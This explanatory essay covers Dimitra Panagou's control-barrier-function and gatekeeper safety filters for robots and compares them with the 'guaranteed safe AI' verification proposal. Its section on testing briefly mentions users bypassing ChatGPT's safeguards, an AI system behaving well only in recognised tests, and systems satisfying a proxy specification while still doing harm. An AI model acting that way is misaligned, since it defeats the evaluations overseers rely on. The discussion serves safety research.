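# Dimitra Panagou's control-theoretic safety and the wider AI safety debate

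## Panagou's work and what safety means in control theory

Dimitra Panagou is a roboticist and control theorist at the University of Michigan who designs controllers for drones, spacecraft, ground vehicles and teams of robots. Control theory studies how to steer a physical system by repeatedly measuring its condition and adjusting its inputs. In this field, safety has the narrow, exact meaning that the system never enters a state its designers have marked as unsafe. Panagou looks for mathematical proof that her machines will meet this standard under stated assumptions. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", in which an AI system carries a quantitative safety guarantee, call for something comparable for a much wider class of systems.

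Panagou received her doctorate in mechanical engineering from the National Technical University of Athens in 2012 and joined Michigan in 2014, according to the biography in *Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Multi-Agent Safety via Trust Adaptation* (2023), Georgia Tech's notice for a seminar she gave there. Her personal page at Michigan, *Dimitra Panagou, Ph.D*, lists her as an associate professor, but her profile at the university's institute for computational science, MICDE's *Dimitra Panagou*, lists her as a professor. Neither page is dated, but the personal page mentions a talk from May 2025, so a promotion since then may explain the difference.

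Two recent invitations indicate her standing among her peers. On 17 December 2024 she gave a plenary lecture, "Towards Safe and Resilient Autonomy using Synergistic Control, Estimation and Learning", at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2024). The programme of the International Conference on Robotics and Automation lists her keynote, "Reliable and Resilient Multi-Robot Systems", for 22 May 2025 (ICRA, 2025).

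### Safe sets and barrier functions

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes its present condition. For a car on a straight road, these are its position and speed. The control input u is whatever the controller can choose, such as the acceleration. Panagou's papers mostly treat systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state would change with no input and g describes how strongly the input affects it.

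Designers then pick a function h of the state and declare the system safe wherever h(x) ≥ 0. Those states form the safe set. The set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it at all later times, and this is what a safety proof in this tradition establishes. The main tool is the control barrier function, or CBF. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, a tutorial on their own research with Panagou as corresponding author, build on the condition

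dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A function h counts as a CBF if, at every state in the safe set, at least one available input satisfies this inequality.

Deep inside the safe set, h is large, so the right-hand side is a large negative number and the system may approach the boundary quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach. At the boundary, h = 0 and the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so h cannot fall. The simplest case is α(h) = kh, where k is a positive constant. The fastest decline the condition then allows is dh/dt = −kh, whose solution h(0)e^(−kt) approaches zero but never reaches it. Any trajectory that obeys the condition keeps h at or above that curve. The theorem also requires the control law to be reasonably smooth, so that the equations of motion have a single solution.

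In practice a nominal controller proposes an input u_nom, often with no regard to safety, and a small optimisation corrects it:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the available inputs u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Because u enters dh/dt linearly, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very fast. In one of the tutorial's simulations, with two cars at a crossing, a standard version took about a millisecond per control step. If the nominal input already meets the condition, the program returns it unchanged. Otherwise, it returns the closest permitted input.

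### A braking car

Take a car travelling at v = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle d = 60 m ahead, with brakes that can slow it by at most a = 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 40 m to stop. A suitable h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop,

h = d − v²/(2a),

which here comes to 20 m. Let u be the acceleration, negative when the car brakes. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition rearranges to

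u ≤ a(h/v − 1).

At 60 m the limit is 5 × (20/20 − 1) = 0, so the car may hold its speed but may not accelerate. If the nominal controller commands 2 m/s² of acceleration, the quadratic program returns zero; if it commands gentle braking, the program leaves the command unchanged. A car still doing 20 m/s at 40 m would have h = 0 and a limit of −5 m/s². That is full braking, and it would stop the car exactly at the obstacle. Since h is never negative inside the safe set, the limit there never drops below −a, the car's full braking, so h is a valid CBF for this car.

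The more obvious choice, h = d, fails. Its rate of change is −v, which does not include the acceleration, so the controller cannot affect whether the condition holds at that instant. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes v ≤ d, which a car at 20 m/s satisfies until it is 20 m away. If the car brakes fully from there, it still collides at about 14 m/s.

Engineers usually respond by differentiating a second time so that the input appears, which gives a higher-order CBF. That alone does not keep the car safe. With α(h) = h at both stages, the limit becomes u ≤ d − 2v, and a car that holds 20 m/s for as long as this allows starts to brake at 40 m. By the time it has to brake at the full 5 m/s², the car has about 33 m left and needs 36 m to stop. Garg and colleagues explain that α can be chosen by tuning when there are no input limits, but that with limits it determines the size and shape of the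 set the controller can keep the system inside. They also present a method by Joseph Breeden and Panagou that constructs a barrier function from the original constraint and the available control force. For constant braking, this function reduces to d − v²/(2a).

### What real machines add

Machines differ from the textbook model in more ways than having limited brakes, and most of the tutorial is about modifying the basic condition to account for these differences.

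When there is no simple formula for the stopping distance, Devansh Agrawal and Panagou shrink the safe set in steps. They compute the lowest value that dh/dt + α(h) can take over all available inputs, and call this b₁. Where b₁ is non-negative, no available input can break the condition on h. They then treat b₁ as a new function to protect and repeat the step as often as necessary. The states that remain after every step form an inner safe set, and the method succeeds if some available input can always keep the system there. Garg and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated cruise control that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front and can brake at no more than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. A standard barrier controller reached its braking limit after 5.9 seconds and left the safe set, while the new controller began braking at 2.9 seconds and stayed inside. However,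 the researchers checked the inner set only approximately, by numerical optimisation, and they describe a systematic way of constructing such sets as ongoing work.

Controllers need a safety margin to handle uncertainty. Suppose wind or friction can disturb the motion by at most γ, and h changes by at most l per unit of change in the state. Tightening the barrier condition by lγ then covers the worst disturbance. For imperfect sensors, Agrawal and Panagou choose an input that would be safe for every state compatible with the current estimate. They tested this on a quadrotor commanded to fly a figure of eight that passed through a physical barrier. The quadrotor slowed down but still crashed with the baseline controller, while theirs kept it clear of the barrier. This flight is somewhat stronger evidence than most of the tutorial's other case studies, which are simulations. The safety proof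 still assumes known limits on the disturbance and the estimation error, so it doesn't cover a gust stronger than the assumed maximum.

A third difficulty is that the theorem assumes the input responds to the state continuously, whereas a digital controller measures the state, sets an input and holds it until the next measurement. The system can cross the boundary between measurements. A large enough safety margin prevents this, but the margin can take up the whole safe set. For a simulated wheeled robot sampled every 0.1 seconds, an earlier published method required a margin of about 10⁴², in units where the robot's test corridor was 0.3 wide. Breeden, Garg and Panagou instead bounded the curvature of h between samples, which reduced the margin to 0.013, and the robot got through the corridor.

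Constraints also come in groups. A warehouse robot must respect a speed limit, stay in its lane and avoid every other robot, and an input that satisfies one condition may violate another. Mitchell Black and Panagou merge the separate functions h₁, h₂ and so on into one, for example

H = 1 − Σ exp(−kᵢhᵢ).

If any hᵢ falls to zero, its term alone equals 1 and H becomes negative, so keeping H non-negative keeps every constraint satisfied. Their algorithm adjusts the weights kᵢ during operation so that the input never loses its influence on H. In simulation, three robots that could not communicate crossed a passage used by six moving agents that made no attempt to avoid them, under ten constraints. However, the theorem assumes unlimited inputs, and nearly every real vehicle has limited ones. Garg and colleagues list handling several barrier functions under input limits as an open problem, with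 only preliminary methods available.

The quadratic program also optimizes the input only for the present instant. In the simulation with two cars at a crossing, a conventional barrier controller stopped both cars, and neither got through. A version by Breeden and Panagou that predicts the cars' paths slowed one and sped up the other. For a satellite on course to hit debris, the predictive controller acted early, while the conventional one acted so late that it needed more than ten times the thrust.

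### Neighbours that may not cooperate

Other robots make safety harder to ensure because their controllers are unknown. Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a robot that must avoid three kinds of neighbour. A cooperative neighbour always moves so that the pair can satisfy the barrier condition. An uncooperative one carries out its own task and ignores other robots, and an adversarial one never moves in a way that would increase the safety margin. The robot does not know which kind it faces, and the kinds are hard to tell apart because a cooperative robot that is dodging an adversary can look uncooperative to a third robot.

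The robot keeps a separate barrier function for each neighbour. The function's rate of change has one part due to the robot's own motion, which it controls, and one due to the neighbour's. The robot relies on an estimate of the neighbour's velocity with a bound on the error, which it could learn from past movements, and the quadratic program assumes the worst-case velocity within that bound.

"Trust" here is a number that the robot computes from the margin by which the barrier condition holds, given the neighbour's behaviour. The robot uses it to adjust α, which the paper takes to be a simple multiplier of h. A larger α lets the two approach faster and get closer to each other. Adjusting α in this way reduces needless caution. In the paper's opening example, a robot with a fixed α backs away from another that is merely crossing its path and ends up far off course. With a trust-based α, it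 slows down, lets the other pass and carries on.

As long as α varies smoothly, safety does not depend on the trust score being right. At the boundary h = 0, so αh = 0 whatever the value of α, and the condition still forbids h from falling further. But Parwana and colleagues prove this for a single barrier constraint, with perfect measurements and unlimited inputs, and leave limited inputs to later work. The assumption of unlimited inputs matters most, because a robot with weak brakes and too high an α could reach the boundary too fast to stop, like the car with h = d.

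### Her stated aims and *Digital Guardians*

In her short public descriptions of her programme, Panagou gives her interest as "safe and resilient (secure) autonomy in complex missions", pursued through "provably correct solutions" to problems where safety and timing are critical. The programme includes machine learning, which is in the title of her 2024 plenary. MICDE lists a current project on safety-critical systems with "AI-in-the-loop components", and the 2024 tutorial includes barrier functions for "certifiable safe learning and exploration" among its open problems. Learning appears in these descriptions as something to combine with proofs, with no suggestion that it could replace them.

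*Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in April 2026, is a broader survey of the resilience of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process, such as connected cars and insulin pumps. Panagou is one of 23 authors. All but the first two are listed alphabetically and no section is credited to individuals, so the paper's positions are those of the whole group.

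The survey also covers resilience, which these researchers define to include coping with disturbances that designers did not foresee and that a proof of forward invariance therefore does not cover. Full recovery from such events is rare, and they propose designing for "just good enough" recovery that preserves the safety-critical functions. One form is a guaranteed switch from the nominal plan to a safe backup, for which they cite gatekeeper, a method from Panagou's group. They also expect people to remain indispensable as a fallback, but note that operators react slowly when they suddenly have to switch from watching to steering.

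Bagchi and colleagues warn that if the formal requirement is wrong, verification can confirm the wrong property. For example, if the designers of the braking car had forgotten cyclists when they defined h, every theorem above would still hold, but cyclists would be no safer. Bagchi and colleagues describe methods that infer requirements from natural language or human demonstrations, and they caution that several different requirements may fit the same evidence. They consider it inevitable that generative AI will play a central part in cyber-physical systems, and they want to ground it in physical reality so that hallucinations do not reach safety-critical equipment. Their long-term goals include models of the physical world that researchers can verify together with the controller.

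The survey does not mention extinction risk or alignment in the sense of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Its passing phrase "aligning ML models with human expectations" refers to training models under logical rules and domain-specific safety constraints. Panagou's own page and the notices for her talks do not mention these subjects either. These sources give no basis for attributing any view on AI risk to her.

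## Safety filters around controllers that nobody has verified

The quadratic program corrects a nominal command the same way wherever the command comes from. The safety proof covers the command that leaves the filter, so the nominal controller can be a neural network, a path planner with a crude model of the vehicle, or a person holding a joystick. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, for example, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) put a filter between a remote pilot and a drone flying at over 100 km/h, and ran all the computation on a 10-gram microcontroller.

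In *Architectures for Safe Autonomy*, the slides for his doctoral defence at Michigan, Agrawal (2025) compares such protection to the safety brake in Elisha Otis's lift of 1854. When the cable breaks, a spring releases and grips the shaft. The brake works whatever the reason for the break, but it does not make the cable more reliable. A robot's equivalent is a backup policy, a known manoeuvre that takes it to a place where it can remain safely.

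Backup policies also help when weak brakes or motors make a valid barrier function hard to find. Engineers often know a good emergency manoeuvre, such as stopping a car or making a quadrotor hover, long before they find such a function.

### How gatekeeper chooses a plan

The method that Bagchi and colleagues cite for switching to a backup is gatekeeper, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2024), in *gatekeeper*, designed to run between a robot's planner and its low-level controller. At each update it does the following:

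1. Simulate the nominal controller from the present state for a time T.
2. Append the backup policy, and simulate that for a fixed further time.
3. Check that the whole trajectory stays within the region that the sensors have confirmed as safe, and that it ends in the backup set, a set of safe states that the backup policy never leaves.
4. Repeat this for different values of T and commit to the plan with the longest nominal segment that passes. If no plan passes, keep the one already committed.

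The braking car is again 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the backup policy is full braking at 5 m/s². The nominal controller would hold the car's speed. Doing so for two seconds and then braking would take 40 + 40 = 80 m, which fails. Doing so for one second takes 20 + 40 = 60 m, which just passes, so the filter commits to that plan. As the car gets closer, the permitted nominal segment shrinks, reaching zero 40 m from the obstacle, where the car brakes fully. If a faulty nominal controller commanded 2 m/s² of acceleration at 50 m, the filter would allow it for about 0.35 seconds before braking.

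The search takes little computation because it varies only one number, T. In one of the paper's simulations, with ten candidate values of T, the median computation time was 3.4 milliseconds.

Some components upstream of the motors still need to be verified, however. In the original version, a planner supplies a desired path, and gatekeeper simulates a tracking controller with that path as its target. The planner can be unreliable, and its path may be physically impossible to follow, but the tracking controller needs a known bound on how far the robot can stray from a feasible path.

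### Why a safe plan is always available

The proof shows, by induction on the updates, that the plan committed at each update stays in the safe set for all future time.

The first plan has to pass the check, which restricts where the robot can start. Suppose the plan committed at update k is safe from then on. If a new candidate passes at update k + 1, it keeps the robot in the confirmed safe region until the robot reaches the backup set, where the backup policy keeps it indefinitely. A simulation lasting a few seconds can therefore establish safety for all time. If no candidate passes, the old plan remains in force and is still safe, because it was safe from update k onwards. So the committed plan is safe at every update, even if the filter never finds another acceptable one.

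Keeping the old plan matters, for example, at a level crossing, where a car must never stop on the tracks. Suppose the car has committed to driving across and stopping on the far side, but halfway over, the nominal controller commands a stop. Every new candidate plan then ends with the car on the tracks, so they all fail, and the car follows the old plan until it is off the tracks.

Wind and sensor errors push a real robot off its plan. If R is a known bound on the resulting deviation, the plan must stay at least R away from anything unsafe. Agrawal and colleagues found that applying the same margin to the backup set could leave the robot safe but stuck there, because any new plan would start from a slightly wrong estimate of its position and might fail the check. They therefore keep the backup set a further distance r from danger, where r bounds the estimation error at the start of a plan.

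### Backup CBF and model predictive shielding

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a review co-authored by Panagou, compares gatekeeper with two other filters that also rely on a backup policy. The comparison covers the states in which each filter leaves the nominal controller alone.

Model predictive shielding, which Osbert Bastani proposed for reinforcement learning, tests a single plan in which the system follows the nominal controller for one update interval, Δt, then switches to the backup policy. If the plan passes, the nominal controller acts for that interval; otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

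Whenever shielding leaves the nominal controller alone, gatekeeper does too. In such a state, the plan with T = Δt has passed. Gatekeeper considers every T up to some horizon, including Δt, so the longest T that passes is at least Δt. Since this is greater than zero, gatekeeper lets the nominal controller act. Kim and colleagues therefore describe shielding as a special case of gatekeeper.

The converse is false, as the level crossing shows. Shielding can bring a car safely to the edge of the tracks, but driving for another tenth of a second and then stopping would leave it on the rails, so it never crosses. Gatekeeper can find a plan to drive for five seconds and stop on the other side.

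Backup CBF simulates only the backup policy, starting from the current state, and uses the smallest safety margin along that trajectory as its barrier function. For the braking car, this gives the same h as before, the distance left after an emergency stop. The usual quadratic program then keeps an immediate switch to the backup policy safe. The method can therefore adjust a command slightly, whereas the other two filters choose between the nominal controller and the backup.

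Kim and colleagues also prove that if Backup CBF does not modify the nominal controller at some state or at any nearby state it considers safe, gatekeeper's check will pass a plan that starts there, follows the nominal controller for a short time and then switches to the backup policy. The plan passes because the backup policy still works from the state where the switch happens. The result does not extend to states on the edge of the region where Backup CBF is inactive. It also assumes a continuous search over T, since the short segment may be briefer than the smallest step that a real implementation tries.

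Both theorems are about how often a filter interferes. All three filters are proven to keep the system in the safe set, so gatekeeper's advantage is that more of the task gets done.

### How much the difference matters in simulation

In the review's hallway task, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s has to reach a goal at the end of a narrow corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps along the corridor at 3 m/s, and the only refuge is a pocket in the side wall. The backup policy is to drive to the pocket and stay there. In the highway task, a car follows a clear lane at 10 m/s while another vehicle moves in the adjacent lane, and the backup policy is to change to an empty lane further over. The figures are averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

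| Filter | Hallway: steps under nominal control | Hallway: reached goal | Highway: steps under nominal control | Highway: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | yes |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | yes |
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | yes |

With shielding or Backup CBF, the robot in the hallway retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle approached and never got through. With gatekeeper, it waited there for the first pass, then left once the simulation showed that it could still switch safely to the backup later. On the highway, shielding and Backup CBF made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear. Gatekeeper checks more plans than shielding, but when the researchers evaluated them in parallel, it took 1.3 milliseconds per step in the hallway, the same as shielding.

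Five trials per task is a small sample, and both tasks favour a filter with a long horizon. Kim and colleagues note that with a short horizon or a coarse search, gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding. A poor backup policy restricts all three filters.

Gatekeeper also offers a way to handle several constraints under limited inputs, which Garg and colleagues listed as an open problem for barrier functions. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) simulated three aircraft flying in formation past 24 forbidden zones. The aircraft entered forbidden zones under a barrier-function controller and under a general trajectory optimiser, but not under gatekeeper. Gatekeeper needed 3.6 seconds of computation for the whole flight, and the optimiser needed 303. The followers' backup policy was to join the leader's path, which a planner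 had already found to be safe, and the simulation ignored collisions between the aircraft. Gatekeeper does not require a barrier function, but someone still has to supply a good backup policy.

### A quadrotor and a gap that was too narrow

Agrawal and colleagues also tested gatekeeper on an 820-gram quadrotor that had to reach a goal through obstacles it had not seen. It built a map from its own depth camera and also did the planning and filtering on board. The planner treated unexplored space as free, while gatekeeper treated it as occupied.

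The planner first sent the quadrotor towards a gap 0.45 m wide. The quadrotor needed 0.58 m, counting its 0.3 m diameter, the resolution of the map and the two safety margins. Gatekeeper rejected the new plans, and the quadrotor stopped and turned on the spot, as its backup policy prescribed. The software then placed a virtual obstacle on the rejected route to make the planner look for another. This happened nine times before the quadrotor found a wide enough passage and reached the goal.

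In the experiment, the filter stopped a planner that was wrong about where the robot could go. The hardware implementation also differed from the theorem. The researchers checked plans with a simplified model of the quadrotor because communication delays between its two onboard computers degraded performance with the full model. They set the margin R to 0.1 m after measuring tracking errors of 5 to 10 cm in flight. This is sensible engineering, but a margin based on test flights is weaker than the worst-case bound in the proof.

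### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee depends on five things being true of the physical system.

Every check is a simulation, so the model of the dynamics must be accurate to within the stated disturbance bound. Sensing errors must also stay within their bound, and any region the robot's map marks as safe must really be safe. *"Provably Safe" in the Wild*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, gives an idea of how hard such conditions are to meet outdoors. It reports 16 field tests of a quadrotor with a barrier-function controller and camera-based position estimates. The controller failed to maintain safety in four of them.

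A safety filter's assumptions about moving obstacles must be correct for the future as well as the present. Agrawal and colleagues simulated a helicopter following the edge of a spreading wildfire and assumed that the fire advances at no more than 8 km/h. The unfiltered planner took the helicopter as far as 32 m into the fire, while gatekeeper kept it at least 49 m away. A faster fire could have overtaken a plan that had passed every check. The quadrotor experiment avoided this problem because the obstacles did not move. The researchers warn that allowing for every possible motion of moving obstacles could quickly leave no region known to be safe.

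The backup policy must work and keep working. According to the proof, the quadrotor can hover indefinitely, but its battery lasts about 15 minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that they left this out. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that adds battery charge to the state and makes the backup policy a return to the charging station. Before each stretch of the mission, the filter checks that the robot has enough energy to get back.

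Finally, the computation must finish in time. If the search for a new plan runs late, the robot still has its old one, so gatekeeper tolerates some delay. But a new plan has to start from where the robot actually is, and the tracking controller must keep running at its full rate, 250 times a second in the paper's simulated quadrotor.

Even if all five hold, the guarantee covers only the constraint the designers wrote down. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show that a barrier-function filter can satisfy its constraint at every moment while driving another part of the state towards infinity, in a system that would have remained stable without the filter. They derive conditions that rule this out and recommend that engineers check them before relying on such a filter.

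### The braking car on a slippery road

Consider the car again at the moment when gatekeeper starts to brake, 40 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. The filter's model says that it can brake at 5 m/s² and will stop exactly at the obstacle. Suppose the road is wet and the car can manage only 3 m/s². Its speed on reaching the obstacle is then

√(20² − 2 × 3 × 40) = √160 ≈ 12.6 m/s,

or about 45 km/h. The filter worked as designed. It found the longest plan that passed, switched on time and applied the brakes fully. At 3 m/s² the car needs about 67 m to stop, so it was already too close at 60 m, when the filter calculated that it had 20 m to spare.

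Gatekeeper's main strength makes this worse. It interferes as little and as late as its model allows, so it uses up distance that a more cautious filter would have kept as a safety margin.

Control theorists have three main replies to errors of this kind. The first is a robust method, which plans for the worst case within a stated bound. If the designers assume that braking may be as weak as 3 m/s², the car starts braking 67 m from the obstacle and stops in time. On a dry road, full braking from that distance would stop it 27 m short of the obstacle. Such caution reduces performance. When Agrawal and colleagues doubled the fire's assumed maximum speed to 16 km/h in the wildfire simulation, the helicopter's average distance from the fire rose from 108 to 148 m and its average speed fell by 19%. The bound can also be wrong. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², a car that starts braking at 67 m hits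 the obstacle at about 16 m/s.

Sensing errors need similar treatment. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) extends Backup CBF to a robot that has only an estimate of its own state. The method surrounds the predicted backup trajectory with an envelope guaranteed to contain the true one, and keeps the whole envelope safe. The paper proves that a permitted input can always do this, assuming known limits on the measurement noise and the estimation error. The proof does not cover disturbances to the motion itself, such as wind.

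Adaptive methods estimate the error while the system runs, so the margin can shrink as data come in. But the car learns how well it can brake mainly by braking, and if it first brakes hard at 40 m, it learns this too late. An adaptive filter therefore has to start with cautious assumptions and relax them. Probabilistic methods bound the chance of a violation rather than ruling it out.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) combines all three. The researchers add a term d(x), which may change over time, to the standard equation of motion to represent whatever the model leaves out. A neural network learns d during operation and updates its estimate twice a second. A second module compares recent predictions with what happened and computes a bound that should contain the network's error with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction, as this technique is called, normally assumes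 that old and new data are interchangeable. Since wind changes, the researchers give recent errors more weight. The barrier controller runs 100 times a second and chooses a command that satisfies its condition for every d within the bound. The robot keeps its distance while poor predictions make the bound wide, and it can move more freely as they improve.

The team flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. The controller, which needed no prior training, kept the quadrotor at a safe distance and became less cautious during the flight. The guarantee holds only with the chosen probability, and it requires the dynamics and the trajectory to vary smoothly, within limits on how fast they can change. A sudden patch of ice may violate that requirement. The probability also applies to each error bound separately, so the chance that every bound holds throughout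 a long flight can be lower.

This model fits wind better than weak brakes because the term d depends on the state but not on the command. If the controller commands braking of 5 m/s² and the brakes deliver only 3, the size of the error depends on the command.

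## How guaranteed safe AI and formal verification compare

The braking car's guarantee depends on a model, and it fails on a wet road because the model is wrong. A group of 17 researchers, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, wants developers of powerful AI to offer the same form of guarantee for a far wider range of systems and harms. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows how well the system meets the specification according to the world model.

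The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and to be conservative where feasible. The specification should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally decided through collective deliberation.

A "guaranteed" result can fall short of certainty. The researchers grade verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc tests are at Level 1 and automated searches for failures at Levels 4 and 5. Only Levels 8 to 10 count as strong. At Level 8, developers know how much of the range of possible situations their search has yet to cover. At Level 9, they have an upper limit on the true probability of failure, provided the world model is right.

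### Why testing alone falls short

Dalrymple and colleagues want testing to continue but consider it too weak on its own for dangerous systems. Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, can reveal failures, but finding none does not show that none exist. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. Test results also apply in deployment only if conditions there resemble the test. A million miles without an intervention suggests that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive towards such cars as they get used to them. An AI system might even recognise the test environment and behave well only there.

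Another problem is that very rare failures are hard to rule out by testing alone. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the statistical rule that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n failure-free hours is about even. Airliners are allowed only about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years. Engineers meet this standard by understanding the system as well as testing it. If their analysis has already made them 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults, n failure-free hours support a forecast of about 10n more. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can understand a neural network that well, so they would surround it with simpler "guards" that engineers do understand. A safety filter is one such guard.

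### The three components in a safety filter

A filter based on a control barrier function has a counterpart to each component. The middle column below is an interpretation and should not be attributed to Panagou or to Dalrymple and colleagues. The right-hand column summarises the proposal's self-driving car example.

| Component | Barrier-function filter on the braking car | Self-driving car in the proposal |
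|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations of motion with a fixed braking limit | Scenarios with models of the vehicle, other road users, weather and human preferences, some of them learned |
| Safety specification | h ≥ 0, so the car can still stop before the obstacle | A partly ranked "rulebook", plus a smaller core specification for the backup system |
| Verifier | A proof completed in advance, plus a check on every command | A quantitative guarantee, plus monitors that check whether the world model still holds |

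A plain safety filter lacks these monitors because it takes its model as given. A monitor that detected rain early enough could switch the car to a backup controller designed for braking at only 3 m/s². If the monitor reacted only once the brakes underperformed, the car would already be too close to stop in time.

The two approaches also differ in how much of the world they have to describe. The braking car's model has two state variables and one limit, whereas other examples in the proposal need models of human physiology or the climate. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from Level 0, with no model, to Level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. They put a learned simulator that nobody can inspect at Level 1, causal models that experts have fully audited at Level 3, and hand-built engineering models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. The last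 rating seems generous, because Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, and nobody derived the car's 5 m/s² that way.

Specifications differ just as much. Dalrymple and colleagues call writing them "routine in automated controller design" and give the example of keeping a system in a safe region. On their scale of 0 to 7, h ≥ 0 would be at Level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers can substitute something measurable, but a capable system that optimises for the substitute may satisfy it and still do harm.

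### What different kinds of verification prove

The guaranteed safe AI proposal leaves open whether developers verify the AI system itself or each of its outputs. Formal verification can be used for either, but the two kinds of proof establish different things.

A proof about a neural network's input-output behaviour covers only the network. Suppose a network reads a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, then issues a braking command. Engineers might prove that at 20 m/s it commands full braking at every distance below 40 m. This would not show that the car stops, because the proof does not model the brakes or the road. Dalrymple (2024) likewise argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of a British research programme, that such properties can express resistance to manipulated inputs but no physical kind of safety. Network size is also a problem. In his talk *Formal Verification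 is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle.

To verify a whole system that contains a neural network, engineers combine the network with the system's equations of motion. If the equations are right, the proof shows that a car never leaves the safe set from any starting state in a given region. Specifications can be easier to write at this level, because engineers can define a collision between a car and a person even though nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian in a camera image.

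A runtime check proves less than verification in advance, but it places no requirements on the network. A barrier-function filter certifies the current command, using a proof about the design that engineers completed beforehand. Panagou's gatekeeper certifies a whole plan, including the switch to a backup. In his thesis, Dalrymple recommends runtime verification where checking every case in advance would take exponential computation.

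A theoretical result also supports checking individual cases. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. This limits how many safe actions a verifier can recognise, but every action it approves can still be safe. Gatekeeper already rejects some safe plans, which reduces performance but does not invalidate its safety proof.

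Runtime checks can still depend on unverified networks. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. They suggest checking that guard with a simpler one, and so on until a guard can be built from conventional components.

### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

The most basic objection to the proposal is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) discusses self-driving cars. Formal methods verify properties of the cars' onboard models, but despite heavy investment, no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. He also cites the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that internal bugs would not make the software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing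 itself or even a short circuit in the computer. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because developers must then convince others that the model matches reality.

Some researchers who favour verification see the same difficulty. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, wants agents to learn world models that a verifier can analyse. He writes that existing methods for verifying agents as they learn either do not scale or assume an accurate model or known dynamics, and that such assumptions fail in open-ended settings. He gives the example of a warehouse robot whose learned model rates a rarely used shortcut as safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but describes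 the necessary world models as still challenging to construct.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and answered, in part, that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable, so they propose specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Nora Ammann, another of the 17, develops this idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without giving an exact value, and that may be enough for a safety proof. Control theorists' worst-case bounds work the same way and have the same drawback. If the set of possibilities is too wide, the verifier can approve almost nothing.

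In the dispute over synthetic DNA, Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body for years. Ammann replies that ruling out infection only requires testing each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Her question is much easier to answer but narrower. As Dickson notes, a DNA sequence could do harm by other routes, such as direct insertion into a cell's genome.

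Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because the AI system's own model may be impossible to inspect, and because a verifier has to account for everything that could go wrong, not just find one plan that works, as an attacker does.

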